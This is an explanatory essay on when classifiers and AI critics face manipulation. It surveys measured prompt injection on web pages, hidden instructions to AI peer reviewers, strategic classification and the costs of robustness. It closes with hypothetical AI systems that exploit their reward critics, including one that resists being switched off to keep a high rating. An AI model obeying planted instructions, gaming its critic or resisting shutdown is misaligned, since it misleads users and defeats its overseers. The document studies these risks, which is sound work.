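When a language model reads a web page, it receives the page's text and the developer's instructions as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. Anyone who can write on the page can therefore plant instructions for the model, a technique called indirect prompt injection. If the model ranks products or screens job applicants, a successful injection manipulates its judgments.

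Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, measured how common prompt injection is on web pages. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injected instructions. The search found 27,860 candidates, many of them tutorials or news articles about prompt injection. The researchers checked by hand and confirmed 12,075 genuine cases on 9,676 of the 1.2 billion pages, or about 8 pages per million. These pages came from 285 of the 24.8 million hosts (the sites that serve the pages), or one in 87,000.

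The sites' own operators had planted about 81% of these instructions, often in headers that a server sends with a page but browsers don't display. Another 18% were in material that other people had posted on a platform, such as job advertisements, and 2% were in comments and similar contributions from users.

Only a minority of the operators were trying to win a better judgement from a model. Adding cases from two search engines for internet-connected machines brought the collection to 15,387 instructions, some with more than one aim. The most common aim, in 8,894 of them, was to disrupt an AI system's work, for example by telling it to output random numbers. Operators also used 4,093 instructions to protect personal data or copyrighted text, and 3,096 to expose visitors that were really AI programs. Only 1,521, about a tenth, were meant to improve the reputation of a person, product or source,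 including 502 demands for positive reviews and 48 attempts to promote a job candidate. Thirteen were meant to extract confidential information.

Khodayari and colleagues then ran 5,200 trials with 13 language models to test whether the instructions worked. Smaller models that received a page as plain text complied most often, in 8% of trials. When the page kept its structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. At the 8% rate, a small model reading random pages from the archive would follow one of these instructions on about one page in 1.5 million.

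But the number could understate or overstate the risk. AI systems don't read pages at random, and one that compares products will mostly visit pages whose owners want to sell something. A search for known phrases also misses new ones. On the other hand, nearly all the instructions in the collection told the model outright to abandon its task, a kind of command that developers have had years to train models against.

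Google (2026), in *AI threats in the wild*, searched the same archive first for typical phrases, then with its language model Gemini, and finally with human reviewers. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, requests that AI programs stay away, and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. Most seemed to come from individual site owners who were experimenting or joking, and Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published. The number it classed as malicious grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google does not give the underlying counts, so the absolute increase is unknown. It expects more and better attacks, because AI systems that can take actions are more rewarding targets and attackers can now automate their work.

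### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

Peer review is a narrower example, in which researchers try to manipulate the language models that reviewers consult, often without permission. In July 2025, the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that some manuscripts on the preprint server arXiv contained instructions to AI reviewers, in white or microscopic text that human readers would not notice. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for typical phrases and found 18 such manuscripts. Most contained only a demand for a positive review or a recommendation to accept. Three contained an outline for the whole review, with four outstanding strengths to praise and some trivial weaknesses to mention.

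The same search found no cases on four other preprint servers, and a search of Google Scholar found none in published papers. Lin calls 18 a lower bound and warns against reading it as a measure of how common the practice is. Authors gain most from a hidden instruction while their paper is under review, and can delete it before they post the paper publicly. Conference submission systems are usually closed to outsiders, so only the authors who forgot to delete the instruction are easy to find. Several of the 18 manuscripts used nearly identical wording, which suggests that researchers copied the trick from one another.

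One author planned to withdraw the paper. Another defended the instruction as a trap for lazy reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin finds this hard to believe because all the instructions in the 18 manuscripts favoured the authors. A real trap would ask for something neutral or absurd, such as a review of a different paper.

It isn't clear that any of the authors benefited. Lin cites an experiment in which injected text raised average review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. But in Lin's own test, hidden instructions made no difference when the user had explicitly asked the model for criticism. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a simple test of one of the instructions found on arXiv, which asked for a positive review with no negatives. The model's review still included negatives. The model rated the paper very highly, but it gave a similar rating without the instruction.

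Publishers had no common policy when the manuscripts came to light. Elsevier prohibited reviewers from using AI, while Springer Nature allowed limited use if they disclosed it. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence gave every paper submitted to its 2026 conference an official AI review alongside the human ones. The AI reviews contain no scores, which would be the most obvious thing for hidden text to inflate. Lin recommends that journals screen for hidden text by comparing the text stored in a file with the text visible in an image of the page.

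A search for suspicious phrases would not catch subtler methods. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a shift from hidden commands to changes that look like ordinary editing. In one experiment it cites, rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI review scores by 0.45 points on average. An author who keeps revising an abstract until a language model rates it highly may end up with the same text as an author who just writes well.

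### Why the counts are hard to compare

| Field | Measured frequency | Method | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages | About 9,000 uncertain samples in a month at one detector | Mostly unfamiliar pages; some blurring, cropping and misspelling | Apruzzese and colleagues |
| Spam | A "small portion" of malicious actions gets past Facebook's filter | Various, including bulk attempts | Apruzzese and colleagues |
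| Malware | One staged attack; not a frequency | Training a copy of the detector | Eykholt and colleagues |
| Face recognition and tax fraud | One criminal case; not a frequency | Synthetic faces sent past the camera | Eykholt and colleagues |
| Content moderation | One participant's remark in a survey of 139 | Trying out comments and sharing the results | Grosse and colleagues |
| Machine learning in industry | 5 of 139 practitioners (3.6%) | Three cases of evasion, two of poisoning | Grosse and colleagues |
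| Language models reading web pages | 8 pages per million; 1 host in 87,000 | Planted instructions, mostly hidden from people | Khodayari and colleagues |
| AI-assisted peer review | At least 18 manuscripts by July 2025 | Hidden text | Lin |

These numbers count different things: samples, actions, people, pages and manuscripts. Several biases also affect them, and they don't all point the same way.

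Successful evasion tends to go unnoticed. A system doesn't flag a phishing page that it gave a low score, or a résumé with hidden text that it ranked near the top. Defenders therefore mainly count attacks that failed, partly failed, or caused enough damage for someone to investigate.

Firms also have reasons to keep quiet. The company that supplied the 9,000 phishing samples is anonymous. Draganovic and colleagues had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to get their screenshots, and one person Grosse and colleagues approached refused to take part because of confidentiality. Companies that suffer embarrassing attacks are presumably even less willing to talk than companies that agree to research projects.

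Staged demonstrations inflate counts of attacks. Researchers carried out three of the four ATLAS cases above, and one of the data-theft attempts that Google shows was a site owner's experiment. The number of entries in such collections therefore partly reflects how active security researchers are.

A few attackers can send many inputs. The 9,676 pages in Common Crawl came from 285 hosts, an average of 34 each. In the larger collection, 54 templates account for 95% of the instructions, and one of them, which tells the model to write a story, appears on 1,463 pages at two hosts. If the operator of one of those hosts changed the site's template, that single decision could noticeably lower the measured frequency of prompt injection on the web. The share of hostile inputs is the right number for estimating how many errors a system will make, but the number of independent attackers is a better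 guide to how many people have a motive to attack.

### Gradient attacks compared with manipulation of any kind

The record contains no confirmed case of a real attacker using a gradient-based attack, whether in the incident database, the phishing samples or the survey. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that outsiders can neither see the gradients of a network intrusion detection model nor easily query it, and that blind changes to network traffic are more practical. Its evidence about real attackers comes from Apruzzese and colleagues, so it shouldn't count as an independent finding. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), also judge such technical attacks improbable in most businesses.

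So criminals probably don't use gradients often. They usually lack access to the model, and blurring a page is easier. But the evidence is weaker than the title *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* suggests. An altered input doesn't show how the attacker found it, and Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may be computing gradients without anyone being able to prove it. They call for forensic methods that could determine whether this is happening. The rarity of these attacks also doesn't show that the classifiers would withstand them. The Proofpoint and Kaspersky demonstrations suggest that an attacker can evade commercial detectors by first training a copy.

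The rate of manipulation by any means varies by field. It is normal in spam and phishing, and defenders have designed their systems to deal with it. On the open web it affects a few pages in a million, and most of the instructions on those pages are crude and have little effect. It also occurs in peer review, but nobody can infer its rate from 18 manuscripts. Designers therefore have no single base rate to apply to a new classifier, and a low rate in one field is weak evidence about another.

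These findings are only partly reassuring for learned critics. Outside attackers have limited access, get slow or no feedback, and must spend their own time on attacks. None of this limits an actor in training, because training already gives it the critic's score for every attempt.

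## What separates a benign environment from an adversarial one?

Suppose 1% of a spammer's messages get past a filter. The spammer can pay $50 to have the text rewritten so that 30% get through, and each delivered message is worth $0.001. On a campaign of a million messages, the rewrite brings in an extra 1,000,000 × 0.29 × $0.001 = $290, for a net gain of $240. On ten thousand messages, it brings in an extra $2.90, for a net loss of $47.10. The rewrite pays for itself at about 172,000 messages. So a large sender will attack this filter and a small one won't, even though its weaknesses are the same for both.

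### Gain minus cost

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, built a general model of this decision. A player called Jury publishes a classifier *f*, which returns +1 for "accept" and −1 for "reject". A player called Contestant starts with an input *x* and submits whichever input *x′* maximises

*f*(*x′*) − *c*(*x*, *x′*)

where *c*(*x*, *x′*) is the cost of changing *x* into *x′*. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so Contestant alters a rejected input only if some accepted input costs less than 2 to reach, and then chooses the cheapest. Jury's aim is to classify the original inputs correctly, whatever Contestant has turned them into.

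"Strategic Classification" gives the example of school admissions. Children whose parents own many books tend to do well at school, so the number of books at home should help predict which applicants will succeed. But books are cheap, and parents who know that schools consider this number can fill an attic with books nobody reads.

Suppose a school wants to admit children from homes with more than 100 books, and a place is worth the price of 60 books to every family. If the school sets the bar at 101 books, any family with at least 42 will buy the rest and get in. If it sets the bar at 160, a family with 101 books will buy 59 more, while a family with 100 would need 60 and so gains nothing. The school then gets exactly the children it wanted, although some of their parents had to buy books they didn't need. This works only because every family values a place equally and pays the same price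 for books. If rich families hardly notice the expense, no single bar will separate the families that started with more than 100 books from those that didn't.

Hardt and colleagues show how to learn such a classifier efficiently from examples when the cost has a simple form, as it does with books. For costs in general, they prove that even coming close to the best classifier is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that even a classifier that no small adjustment would improve can be hard to find.

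They also tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of which were spam. They assumed that changing the number of words or capital letters cost a spammer little, and that removing a web address or phone number cost ten times as much because the spammer would lose revenue without one. Their classifier beat a standard one even when spammers changed their messages only a little and the cost estimates were wrong. However, they computed the spammers' responses from an assumed cost function, so the test doesn't show how real spammers would have reacted.

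### Seven conditions

The spam calculation suggests conditions that make an environment adversarial, each of which affects either the gain from fooling a classifier or the cost of doing so.

1. Someone or something gains from the error. The gain can be money, a place at a school or just a laugh. A training algorithm wants nothing, but it has a similar effect when it strengthens whatever scored well.
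2. It controls part of the input. The spammer writes the message, whereas a patient has little influence over the pixels of an X-ray.
3. It sees the score or its effects. Without feedback, the spammer can't tell a good rewrite from a bad one. Hardt and colleagues consider secrecy a weak protection, because details leak and outsiders can often work out the rules from the decisions.
4. It can try again. Even at a pass rate of 1%, someone with 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.
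5. A successful input can be reused. The $50 rewrite pays because one text serves a million messages. If each message needed its own rewrite, the spammer would spend $50 to earn a fraction of a cent.
6. The classifier stays fixed for long enough. If an update blocked the new text after 100,000 messages, the rewrite would have earned $29 and lost $21.
7. No cheaper route leads to the same gain. A spammer who can buy a trusted sender's account for $20 may not need the rewrite.

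People can deliberately manipulate a classifier only if they gain from changing its output and control some of its input. The other conditions affect whether manipulation is worthwhile, so an environment can be more or less adversarial. For example, the researchers who hid instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts may have had no feedback, but adding a line of white text took almost no effort.

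Penalties can also make manipulation unprofitable. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) proposes adding the risk of an audit to models like Hardt's. If audits exposed a tenth of rewritten spam campaigns and each exposure cost the sender $3,000, the expected loss of $300 per campaign would exceed the $240 profit.

### What an attacker may submit, and what else would work

Much of the early research on adversarial examples ignored these conditions. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) reviewed the literature on defences and found well over fifty papers with the same rules, under which the attacker receives a randomly chosen input, such as a photograph, and may change it only slightly. They also looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make undetectable changes, and found no compelling example.

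Real attackers usually have more freedom. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to keep the fight watchable, but viewers won't mind if the picture is cropped or filmed from a television screen. A spammer can write any message that still carries the advertisement. A thief can hold anything in front of a stolen phone that unlocks by face recognition.

A defence that assumes the wrong limits on an attacker can fail completely. Gilmer and colleagues tested an MNIST classifier that had withstood many attempts to fool it with small pixel changes. When they changed the background freely and left the digit alone, the classifier got every image wrong. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled it, half the time in no more than six tries, and required no knowledge of the network.

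An attacker may not need to alter anything. In what Gilmer and colleagues call a "test set attack", the attacker submits ordinary inputs and waits for a mistake. Many defences make this attack easier because they lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, partly disagreed with the others' view that more errors should only make a classifier easier to attack. He argued that the number of errors matters less than whether they are easy to find, work repeatedly and fool several models.

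Attackers often also have an easier option that doesn't involve machine learning. Researchers have designed stickers that make a self-driving car misread a stop sign, but someone who wants to cause a crash can knock the sign over or put a bag over it. A driver who wants to avoid traffic fines can coat the number plate with a spray intended to overexpose photographs, which would also stop a human reviewer from reading the plate. These options make attacks on the classifier less likely, but they don't make the road safer, and a self-driving car has to cope with missing stop signs anyway.

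### How much access attackers get

The company that runs a classifier largely determines how much outsiders can control, see and retry. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 271 people who work with AI about what access their systems gave to third parties.

Most commonly, in 32.8% of replies, outsiders could submit inputs and see the outputs but could not access the model or its training data. In another 25.1%, outsiders had access to none of these, and in 1.8% they had access to all of them. A quarter of participants skipped at least one of the relevant questions. Only 4.1% of the systems met the usual requirements for a gradient attack, which are access to the model and the ability to submit inputs. The share rises to 34.6% if model access is not required.

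Most companies that allow queries allow either very few or an unlimited number. Of the participants, 36.5% reported that outsiders could make no queries, 15.5% fewer than 100, and 15.6% an unlimited number. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, yet eight of the eleven published attacks in the comparison needed that many. Many of these attacks would therefore fail against a system with a low limit.

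But a low query limit doesn't guarantee safety. The gradient-free attack that Eykholt and colleagues tested usually needed fewer than 100 queries, and the winners of the phishing contest needed only a handful per detector. Almost half of the participants (48.1%) also reported fine-tuning third-party models (training them further on their own data). If the original model is public, an attacker can download it and practise on a model similar to the target.

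Grosse and colleagues ran the survey from April to July 2023 and excluded people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. The survey is therefore better evidence about conventional classifiers than about language-model judges.

### When a robust model is worth its cost

Raff and colleagues conclude for similar reasons that most companies don't need robust models (ones that attackers can't easily subvert). Training a robust model can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation, and the model is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs.

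They compare the harm from the two kinds of model. Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy lost by making the model robust. Suppose every attack fools the ordinary model, the robust model errs on attacks no more often than on other inputs, and all errors cost the same. Setting the two error rates equal gives

(1 − *p*)(1 − *A*) + *p* = 1 − *A* + *z*

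which simplifies to *z* = *Ap*. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having, even if training it costs nothing extra.

Robust image classifiers have lost a lot of accuracy on unattacked images. FAR.AI gives ImageNet accuracies of 91% for the best ordinary classifier and 74% for a robust one, which fell to 43% under attack. If every attack succeeded against the ordinary classifier, attacks would have to make up about 28% of all inputs before the robust one made fewer errors. This threshold varies with the model and the type of attack. In a comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, one defence became worthwhile when attackers were present 7.1% of the time.

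These thresholds apply only if all errors are equally harmful. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since a bank may recover a loan it approved by mistake, but not money that a fraudster has moved abroad. If an error on an attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model would be worth having even if its accuracy fell from 95% to about 47%. The choice of model therefore depends on how harmful each kind of error is, as well as on the rate of attacks.

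Raff and colleagues also examined eight alleged real cases, mostly from MITRE's ATLAS list, and looked for reasons to doubt that each posed a real risk.

| Alleged attack | Main objections from Raff and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Adding harmless text to malware to get past Cylance's antivirus software | Outsiders discovered and reported it; no confirmed criminal use |
| Copying a machine-translation service by querying it | An academic exercise with one language pair; a thief would need far more for a rival product |
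| Clearview AI's exposed data | Outsiders reported it; the cause was a lapse in ordinary security |
| Wearing a printed patch on a hat to evade face recognition | An academic exercise; the patch attracts attention |
| Evading Proofpoint's spam model | Outsiders reported it; other parts of the filter still worked |
| Tax fraud in China with synthetic faces | Other identity checks could have greatly reduced the risk |
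| Microsoft's Bing allegedly copying Google's search results | None, but neither side needed machine learning |
| Playing a sound to fool a voice-recognition system | An academic exercise that seems to require a known room and distance |

The sorting is only weak evidence that manipulation is rare. Raff and colleagues left out cases that relied on human effort alone, such as when Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to write racist messages, but those cases would count as manipulation of a learned critic. The objection to the Chinese case is that better identity checks were available, but the fraudsters still obtained $77 million.

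Their strongest point is that attackers usually have easier options than manipulating the model. Someone who could secretly alter a hospital scan to change a diagnosis, for example, could more easily alter the medical record. They make exceptions for governments, banks and companies that supply models to others. They also expect that as a company improves its ordinary security, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest option left.

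### Does the advice still hold in 2026?

The argument first appeared in a 2023 preprint by Raff and colleagues, and none of its eight cases involves a language model used as a judge. Such a judge is easier to attack because the attacker can write an instruction in plain English, without any knowledge of machine learning. If the model is publicly available, an author can also test a paper on it repeatedly before submitting.

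Attack rates on the open web still support the advice. At the rate Khodayari and colleagues found, 8 pages per million, robustness would be worth less than a thousandth of a percentage point of a 95%-accurate model's accuracy if all errors were equally harmful. If an error on an attack were 1,000 times as harmful as other errors, robustness would be worth about three quarters of a point.

But a judge that ranks products or reviews papers mostly reads text written by people who want a good result. The advice is still reasonable for a company whose model only sorts its own invoices, but it is much weaker for a language model that decides which submissions to accept.

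Automation could also make more attacks worthwhile. If an AI system rewrote the spam message for $1 instead of $50, the break-even point would fall from about 172,000 messages to about 3,400, and many small senders would have a reason to attack. Google's forecast of more automated attacks doesn't show how much the cost has fallen. The experiment in which rewriting papers raised their AI review scores is more direct evidence that editing for a judge's approval can work, though it doesn't show what it would cost to have an agent find the best edits.

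### How a score changes what it measures

A benign environment can become adversarial without any change to the classifier. Suppose a bird-naming app labels 20 photographs a month "rare eagle", and 15 of them show one. Then a conservation agency starts paying landowners $500 for each eagle the app confirms. If landowners now get 30 photographs of stuffed eagles past the app each month, only 15 of its 50 confirmed sightings are real. Its precision has fallen from 75% to 30%, although it classifies ordinary photographs exactly as before.

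This is an example of Goodhart's law, a principle from financial policy that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their goal. Gilmer and colleagues regard adversarial examples as a special case of it. The law has exceptions. The school with the bar at 160 books still gets the right children because it has allowed for how parents will respond.

Performative prediction is a broader idea. It covers any prediction that influences what it predicts, whether or not anyone is cheating. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a cycle in which people deploy a model, its predictions change the world, and the changed world supplies the data for the next model. Perdomo and colleagues, who introduced the framework in 2020, measure a model's performance by its performative risk:

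PR(θ) = expected value of ℓ(*z*; θ), with *z* drawn from *D*(θ)

θ is the model's weights, *z* is a case, and ℓ is the size of the model's error on that case. *D*(θ) is the distribution of cases that arises once the model is in use. An ordinary test draws cases from a distribution that existed before deployment. For the bird app, these would be the photographs people sent before anyone could make money from eagles.

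*When Predictions Shape Reality* claims that performative effects occur whenever a prediction concerns people. This seems too broad, since a forecast that nobody sees or acts on changes nothing. The effects can also be benign. If doctors prevent an illness that a model predicted, the prediction turns out wrong, but this is what everyone wanted.

Retraining on new data may restore accuracy without restoring what the designers cared about. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately and efficiently, regardless of how the predictions affect them, but shows that such predictions are often undesirable. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail may be accurate only because it frightens depositors into withdrawing their money.

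Spam filtering has gone through this change repeatedly. In *Adversarial Classification*, a summary of his research with Nilesh Dalvi and others, Domingos (2004) observed that most methods for learning from data assume that the learner does not affect the source of the data, while spammers and fraudsters change their behaviour to defeat it. A classifier could therefore get worse soon after deployment, and the only remedy at the time was to keep rebuilding it by hand.

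Dalvi, Domingos and their colleagues proposed calculating the spammer's best response in advance, so that the filter could allow for it. They assumed that the spammer knew the filter perfectly. Lowd and Meek called this assumption unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning* (2005) and studied how a spammer could learn enough about a filter to attack it. According to the website 150sec, early spammers could not reliably tell which messages had arrived.

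Who moves first also matters. If spammers settle on a trick, such as misspelling the words that filters look for, the defender can collect examples and train a new filter on them. Gilmer and colleagues cite a filter that countered this trick. But spammers can adapt to a filter that comes first and stays fixed. A filter that was accurate on last month's spam may therefore be less accurate on next month's, especially if spammers have noticed that it blocks their messages.

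### Six settings compared

For an actor in training, the alternative to an exploit is usually to do the task properly. If the task is easy, doing it properly may be the easier way to get a high score, and training may find it first. If the task is hard, an exploit may be easier, such as covering a mess instead of cleaning it up. A planner faces a similar choice each time it compares plans, though people disagree about whether that makes it an adversary of its critic.

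The table gives typical conditions for six settings. A new use for the score could change any of them.

| Condition | Photo sorting | Medical imaging | Spam filter | Judge of submitted papers | Reward model during training | Planner's value function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from an error | Almost none | Occasional, such as a false insurance claim | Sales | Acceptance | Training strengthens high-scoring outputs | The planner selects high-scoring plans |
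| Control of the input | Full, but unused | Little | Any text that carries the advertisement | The whole paper | The whole output | The choice of plan |
| Sight of the score or its effects | Yes | Rare | Partial | Late, unless authors can test on the same model | Every score | Every score |
| Further attempts | Unlimited | Few | Many | Few submissions, but many private tests | Often thousands | As many as computing time allows |
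| Reuse of a success | Pointless | Limited | Easy until the filter changes | Easy; authors copy one another | Training turns it into a habit | Possible, but one success may be enough |
| Fixed classifier | Usually | Often for long periods | Only between updates | Usually for a round of reviews | Often for a whole training run | During each search |
| Cheaper route to the same gain | Not applicable | Altering the record | Sometimes, such as a trusted account | Rarely; a better paper takes more work | Doing the task well, if it is easy | A good plan, if one is available |

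## Does an AI system that seeks a critic's approval act as its adversary?

In the 2000s, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and then using what they learned as the basic values of more intelligent machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, objected that a superintelligent machine of this kind might fill space with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied in 2006 that anyone who could build such a machine could also build a recogniser more accurate than any person, and that tiny pictures would not fool that recogniser.

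Hibbard's recogniser was a learned critic, and he assumed that its accuracy on ordinary people would carry over to anything a powerful machine might make. Whether that is reasonable depends partly on whether the machine would look for the recogniser's mistakes. Unlike a spammer, who sets out to fool a filter, a tidying robot isn't designed to fool its critic.

### A search that favours overrated plans

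Byrnes's argument that it would look for them is a response to an architecture that the AI researcher Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. In LeCun's design, a world model predicts the results of possible actions. A fixed "intrinsic cost" module measures how bad each result is, like pain or hunger, and a trainable critic predicts that cost further into the future. The system searches for actions with the lowest expected cost. LeCun suggested that the cost module could include social drives, such as enjoying human company, but he didn't specify how to build them.

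Byrnes guessed at the details. People watch early video from the robot and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with people, whether it is in their company, whether people nearby are joyful, whether anyone is praising it, and whether anyone is in pain. Engineers train a network to predict a weighted average of the ratings, with pain counting negatively. They then freeze the network and install it in the cost module.

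The frozen network will have to rate scenes unlike any in the video, and the trainable critic will have to predict ratings for plans unlike any the system has tried. Both will make mistakes. These might do little harm if unfamiliar scenes and plans arrived at random, but the system chooses among them by their ratings, so it favours the ones that its networks overrate.

Byrnes illustrates this with a system that gets good ratings from watching films of happy people. These ratings are already mistaken, because the people aren't actually present. The system starts making its own films, and while adjusting the settings in a video-editing program, it discovers that certain textures raise the rating enormously. It has found an adversarial example for a network inside itself, and it plays the film on a loop. If people then want to switch the film off, the system has a reason to resist them, because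 it would lose the high rating.

In another of Byrnes's examples, the system straps people into beds and gives them morphine and heroin until they are delirious and keep thanking it. The network might score this scene very highly for joy, company and praise, and detect no pain. But a human rater who answered the five questions literally might give the same scores, so the fault is in the questions, and a more accurate network wouldn't help. Byrnes thinks some failure of this general kind is likely, though he doesn't claim that the system would inevitably drug people. He points out that he isn't trying to get heroin himself, although his brain would presumably find it rewarding.

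The problem gets worse as a system gains more options. A system that can invent new technology can consider plans that would change the world in unprecedented ways. If the critic badly overrates one of these plans, it will stand out from the others. Byrnes adds that the system would see the plan as a brilliant solution that nobody had thought of, not as cheating.

Someone on an AI safety forum asked where the adversary would come from, since there is no "malicious ghost" in the machine. One commenter answered that it was the agent's own planning module. Because this module searches for the plan with the highest score, it also searches for plans that the critic overrates, although no part of the system has that purpose. Another commenter compared this to players of a fantasy game who find that the rules let them make a huge explosive from bread, garlic and a healing potion. The players have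 nothing against the person running the game, but they ruin every battle that person has planned.

### How much a clean record proves

Zack Davis argues in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) that a function that can tell whether an action looks good, and is right virtually all the time on natural inputs, may still be unsafe for guiding an enormous search through unnatural ones.

He describes an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues in which a network had to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in many dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 10 million random samples. Its boundary between the two classes was an ellipsoid, which should have fitted between the spheres. But most of the ellipsoid's axes were too short or too long, so the boundary cut through one sphere or the other, leaving some points on the wrong side.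 The 10 million samples included none of these points, though someone who knew the lengths of the axes could have found one immediately.

Davis is nevertheless fairly hopeful about making classifiers robust. He cites work by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, who trained image classifiers to resist small changes and then searched for larger changes that still fooled them. The successful changes measured up to 30 on a scale where two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130. These changes also altered what people reported seeing when the pictures appeared for less than a second, while random changes of size 30 had no effect on people. The robust classifiers therefore shared some of their remaining weaknesses with human vision.

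In 2018, Yudkowsky expected that networks trained in the usual way would always have "squiggles", strange errors that a powerful intelligence could find, and that no realistic amount of computing power would remove them. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, disagreed, guessing that a large enough network with enough data would probably become robust through adversarial training. Davis reads the newer results as a sign that Christiano may be right.

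One reader objected that adversarial training requires a description of what the attacker may do and correct labels for the attacked inputs. With photographs, engineers can assume that a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat. A planner that can rearrange the world is not limited to slight changes, and people may not be able to label its more unusual outcomes correctly. The experiment with human viewers also supports this objection, because it shows that a search against a network can find inputs that mislead the people who would label them.

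### Ability and incentive

Some uses of a critic create more pressure to exploit it than others. FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* rates five families of alignment methods, each with a main system that acts in the world and a helper model used to train or check it.

| Method | Main system's ability to exploit the helper | Its incentive to do so | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
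| Reinforcement learning on a reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, in which AI helps people to judge AI | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation, then amplification by consulting copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools, such as tests and inspection of the network | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

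FAR.AI's ratings of ability and incentive are subjective. It bases ability on how much computing power the main system has and how much it knows about the helper, from a rough idea of the method to full access to the weights. Incentive depends mostly on whether the main system is trained to increase the helper's output. When the helper is a reward model, the main system is trained to do this, so exploiting the helper is part of the training objective. A system that imitates demonstrations only has to match them, and the nearest thing to an exploit is copying them too closely. However, imitation stops at about human performance.

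Amplification is an attempt to get past that limit. The system breaks a hard question into parts and puts them to copies of itself. It has good information about its own weaknesses, so it is well able to find questions that would make a copy fail, but it has a reason to avoid them. Still, an error in one answer could spread to all the answers that depend on it.

Auditing tools don't supply a training signal, but if engineers abandon every training run that fails a test and keep the runs that pass, they are still selecting systems for passing the test, much as researchers overfit to a benchmark. A system that understood its situation and had long-term goals might also deliberately try to pass, but it would have only partial knowledge of the tests and could not practise on them.

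### Shaped by scores, or seeking them?

The argument that such a system isn't its critic's adversary starts from how training works. In one forum exchange, two participants used the name ActorCriticBot for a design in which an actor learns from a critic's scores, as the tidying robot does. One participant argued that training optimises this actor using the critic's scores without making it optimise for them. When deciding what to do, the actor responds to features of its situation that preceded good scores in the past, rather than estimating the critic's score for each plan and picking the highest.

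Suppose the critic would score counterfeiting money as highly as earning it by doing the task. If the actor never counterfeited money during training, the critic never scored counterfeiting, so no update made the actor more inclined to do it. The actor was rewarded for finishing tasks, so it learned to care whether the task is done. On this argument, an error in the critic is harmless if the actor never encountered it during training.

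The other participant replied that the critic's scores also teach the actor what the critic overvalues. If the critic overvalues blue diamonds, training will push the actor harder towards them, and the actor will probably develop a lot of internal machinery that responds to blueness. A sufficiently intelligent actor in a new room with a bucket of blue paint may then paint the diamonds, because it has learned the critic's bias from experience and generalised it.

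How much an actor learns about the critic depends on the algorithm. In the tidying robot's loop, described earlier, the critic scores only what happened. In some other algorithms, the actor receives the critic's gradient, which shows which small change to an action would raise the score, even if the actor has never tried it. The same kind of information was used to make a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. The second participant thought that an actor with access to the gradient would learn faster and would also learn more about the critic's weaknesses.

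The two agreed about a third design, ThermodynamicBot, which gives each possible course of events *h* a probability

P(*h*) ∝ *p*(*h*) · exp(*U*(*h*)/*T*)

Here *p*(*h*) is the world model's estimate of how likely *h* is, and *U*(*h*) is the critic's score. The lower the "temperature" *T*, the more the score matters. At a high temperature, the bot mostly expects and does ordinary things. As *T* approaches zero, it puts all its weight on the *h* with the highest score. Both participants accepted that this bot needs a critic with no exploitable errors.

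They disagreed about whether anyone would build it. The defender of ActorCriticBot thought that weighing every possibility was a bad way to plan, for both practical and safety reasons, so no competent system would do it. The other replied that for some simple world models an efficient method gives the same result as checking every possibility, and that a neural network could approximate it for others. A limited planner would overlook good plans as well as exploits. There is no reason to expect the plans it overlooks to be the ones the critic misjudges, and improving the world model would make it better at finding both exploits and good plans.

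### Direct and amortised optimisation

The machine-learning researcher Beren Millidge has a useful pair of terms for this difference. A direct optimiser searches for the best option each time it faces a problem:

*a* = the action that maximises *U*(*s*, *a*)

where *s* is the situation and *U* the score. A chess program that examines positions many moves ahead works like this. An amortised optimiser uses a function that it learned from many earlier cases:

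*a* = *f*(*s*)

An AI system that seeks a critic's approval does its heavy computation during training, and all later uses draw on that work. Similarly, a chess player can see a good move at a glance because of earlier practice.

Extra thinking time helps a direct optimiser find higher-scoring options, including exploits. An amortised optimiser's answer depends on the cases it learned from and changes little with extra time, so a tidying robot with only a learned policy might never find the poster exploit.

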